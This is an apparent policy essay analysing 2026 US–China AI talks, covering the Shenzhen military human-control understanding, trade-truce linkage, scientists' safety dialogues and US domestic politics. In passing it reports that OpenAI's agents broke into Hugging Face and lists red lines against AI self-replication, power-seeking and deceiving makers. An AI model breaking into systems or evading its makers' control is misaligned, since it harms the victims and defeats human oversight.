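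The dialogue's November exchange has not been confirmed. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set it for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. By 4 December, no account of a meeting that day had appeared. Officials may have postponed the exchange, or held it and decided not to announce it until Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If it didn't happen, both governments missed a date they had published two months earlier.

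Other contacts have gone ahead. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November but announced no specific agreement, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. Military officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval safety in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the officers in Shanghai reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027. A useful AI incident channel would similarly need shared rules about what is unsafe and regular meetings to review what went wrong.

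### Human control and "globalist regulation"

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people must manage. He added, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had an understanding that people should take part in every military decision involving AI and that no AI system should carry out major military actions on its own.

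The two statements are compatible. Trump was objecting to international bodies that could tell Americans what to build. The understanding Bessent described restricts how armies use AI, leaves each government to police itself and does not limit development. It may not require a change in American practice, since Pentagon policy has long required people to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and nobody has explained how the understanding would affect it.

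The Shenzhen understanding is much vaguer than the Lima statement, which covered one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and was published by both governments. The Shenzhen understanding covers all major military action but appears in no written statement, and the only description of it comes from Bessent. China's foreign ministry mentioned no limit on weapons in its account of the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. In the second case, an AI system could choose hundreds of targets after a single human approval. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has said how the understanding would work in practice.

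### Does the frame prevent talks?

Washington and Beijing can talk about AI risk while Americans frame AI as a race with China. Biden and Trump both used that frame, and both reached agreements on AI with Xi. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times).

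Framing AI policy around competition with China may even have made the talks easier to arrange. Trump told the same reporters that China was second in AI and that no other country was close. Someone who believes this has an obvious partner for talks about dangerous AI and doesn't need to persuade many governments.

Competition framing doesn't explain the 28-month delay between the Geneva talks and the next official round. American politicians were talking about a race with China in 2023 and in 2026, when the governments were holding talks, much as they were during the gap. The tariff war and the change of president are better candidates for why talks stopped and started.

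### Do the talks deal with misuse and loss of control?

The critics have a stronger case if they mean that the talks have little substance. In three years the two governments have published one specific commitment, the uncontroversial one about nuclear weapons. They have published no joint work on keeping AI from helping criminals or terrorists, or on what to do about a system that escapes its operators' control. Bessent's speech named the right subjects, and Xi's request for human control is consistent with it, but so far these are only intentions.

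It is less clear that the competition frame is to blame. The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and the new dialogue is only a few months old. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also among the riskiest things for rivals to share, whatever they think of each other. China bears some responsibility too, since its delegation used part of the only Geneva meeting to complain about chip restrictions.

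Bessent's comments on misuse are the best evidence against framing AI policy around competition with China. On CNBC he said that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This omits the most alarming attack of the summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and makes misuse a reason to compete harder. An official who thinks this way will want China to report its incidents but may see little need to report American ones, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to keep using a channel that worked like that. The cyberattacks he was referring to may well be real, and Chinese models with weak safeguards would be a good subject for the dialogue if the Americans were willing to discuss their own failures as well.

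Several steps would show that the talks had become substantive. The governments could send the people who test models (CAISI's staff and their Chinese counterparts) along with the trade negotiators. They could publish a list of events that each must report, or hold an exercise in which one side reports a fictional incident and the other has to respond. None of these steps would reveal much about how to build a better model.

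### Could the talks limit development?

American officials have said that the talks will not lead to limits on what companies build. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent distinguished the military understanding from what he called the SI race, in which the United States "must stay ahead".

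Trump has left some room for cooperation. After the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection is economic and would hold even if China had no AI industry. Similarly, the administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI, a position that rests on its dislike of international bodies and would apply even to rules written by friendly democracies.

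China hasn't publicly asked for limits on AI development either. Xi has offered open-source models, help for developing countries and a shared platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. He objects to one country dominating AI but hasn't proposed a cap on how powerful AI can become. Even if Trump stopped talking about winning, there would be no public Chinese proposal for a joint slowdown for him to accept.

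A country that wants to stay ahead could still accept some joint limits. If the United States and China both agreed to improve their models at half the present speed, the United States would still be ahead, and each month of its lead would become two. A ceiling on capability would let China catch up once American developers had reached it. An American official who cares only about the lead should therefore oppose a ceiling but could accept a speed limit. Chinese officials have the opposite preference, because a speed limit would keep them in second place, and Chinese newspapers attacked Amodei's plan on similar grounds. Rivalry makes a joint limit harder to agree because the two sides have opposite preferences about its design, and softer American language would not change those preferences.

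### Trade, leaders and incidents

The trade truce explains the timing of the talks better than anything said about AI. The talks restarted after the truce, the same two negotiators handle both subjects, and officials have been preparing the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations. This gives the dialogue senior negotiators with regular access to both presidents, but it also means that trade disputes could disrupt it. Beijing has cut off useful contacts to show displeasure before, including military talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024.

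The truce runs until 10 January 2027. According to headlines in Ámbito, Trump has since threatened new tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China and other economies, which China called a political manoeuvre. If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop with it, that would be strong evidence that the talks depended on the trade truce. If the talks continued, the two governments would have shown that they value them for their own sake.

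The leaders' personal interest matters too. The two governments have reached almost all their agreements on AI, from Woodside to Shenzhen, when their leaders met. The only separate round of talks under Biden produced nothing. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes how Xi went to the airport to meet Trump, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and how Trump told him there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An arrangement that depends on two men could end when either leaves office. Warmth between the leaders also can't explain why they chose to discuss AI, since George Chen, a consultant quoted in the same article, thought farm trade a much easier subject.

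Frightening events probably explain that choice. Mythos alarmed Washington in April, and Bessent, who had helped to warn the banks about it, was soon leading the American side of the AI talks with China. The Hugging Face attack came in July, after the governments had agreed in May to restart talks, but it may have influenced what they agreed in September, since officials would want an alert channel after a week in which nobody knew whose agents had broken into a company. Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September probably had less effect, because preparations were already under way. Xinhua's *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026) records that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman answered questions on 7 September about reports that the two countries would hold AI talks within weeks.

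These causes worked together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. All of them could lead the governments to hold talks while the language of a race continued.

### Scientists without governments

Unofficial meetings have discussed AI risk in more depth. In 2023, before the Woodside summit, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, the *Financial Times* reported in January 2024. Anthropic later became one of the strongest supporters of keeping chips from China, so it evidently thinks it can compete with China and still hold such talks.

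The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together leading Western and Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. It began in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the official talks in Geneva, the scientists agreed on red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. In Venice in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. They met in Shanghai in July 2025, the week the US government published its Action Plan, and called for work on keeping advanced AI under human control.

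So the competition frame didn't stop scientists from discussing loss of control in detail during months when their governments weren't discussing it at all. But this is limited evidence of what governments could agree on, because the organisers invited people who already took the danger seriously, and none of them had to give up chips or a lead in AI. The signatories also couldn't make companies obey their red lines. The subjects Bessent listed in November resemble what the scientists had been asking for, but he may have got them elsewhere, because the same ideas had been circulating at government summits since 2023.

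### What cooperation costs at home

In spring 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists on a Capitol Hill panel and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, the group Meta funded to advertise against state AI laws, said that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that politicians like Sanders were "walking right into it". At about the same time, Bessent wrote his post about the danger of letting any other country set the global standard.

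This episode is a good example for critics of the China frame. Kelly could make Sanders look suspect because of the people he was with, without showing that anything he said about AI was false. A less secure politician might see this and decline the next invitation. But there is no evidence of how many did, and Sanders is a poor guide to how others would behave because he has been in Congress since 1991 and is used to such attacks.

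Within days, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead. By November he was describing an exchange of testing methods with China in terms that Sanders could have used. The political risk of cooperating with China seems to depend a good deal on who does it. A Republican administration that talks constantly about winning is harder to accuse of being soft on Beijing than a socialist senator is, and it may be able to make agreements that would have caused a Democratic president much more political trouble.

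That protection isn't complete. The Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections, and Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told VOA that Congress could complicate the administration's China policy through hearings and investigations. Members who want to embarrass Trump could portray an exchange of testing methods as giving secrets to Beijing. Some Democrats would probably rather push him further. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who once bought the advertisement telling Trump to win the AI war, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. VOA reports that the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. If she and her colleagues press for a pause, the first objection will almost certainly be about China, and a dialogue in which Chinese officials had shown what they were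 prepared to do would help them answer it.
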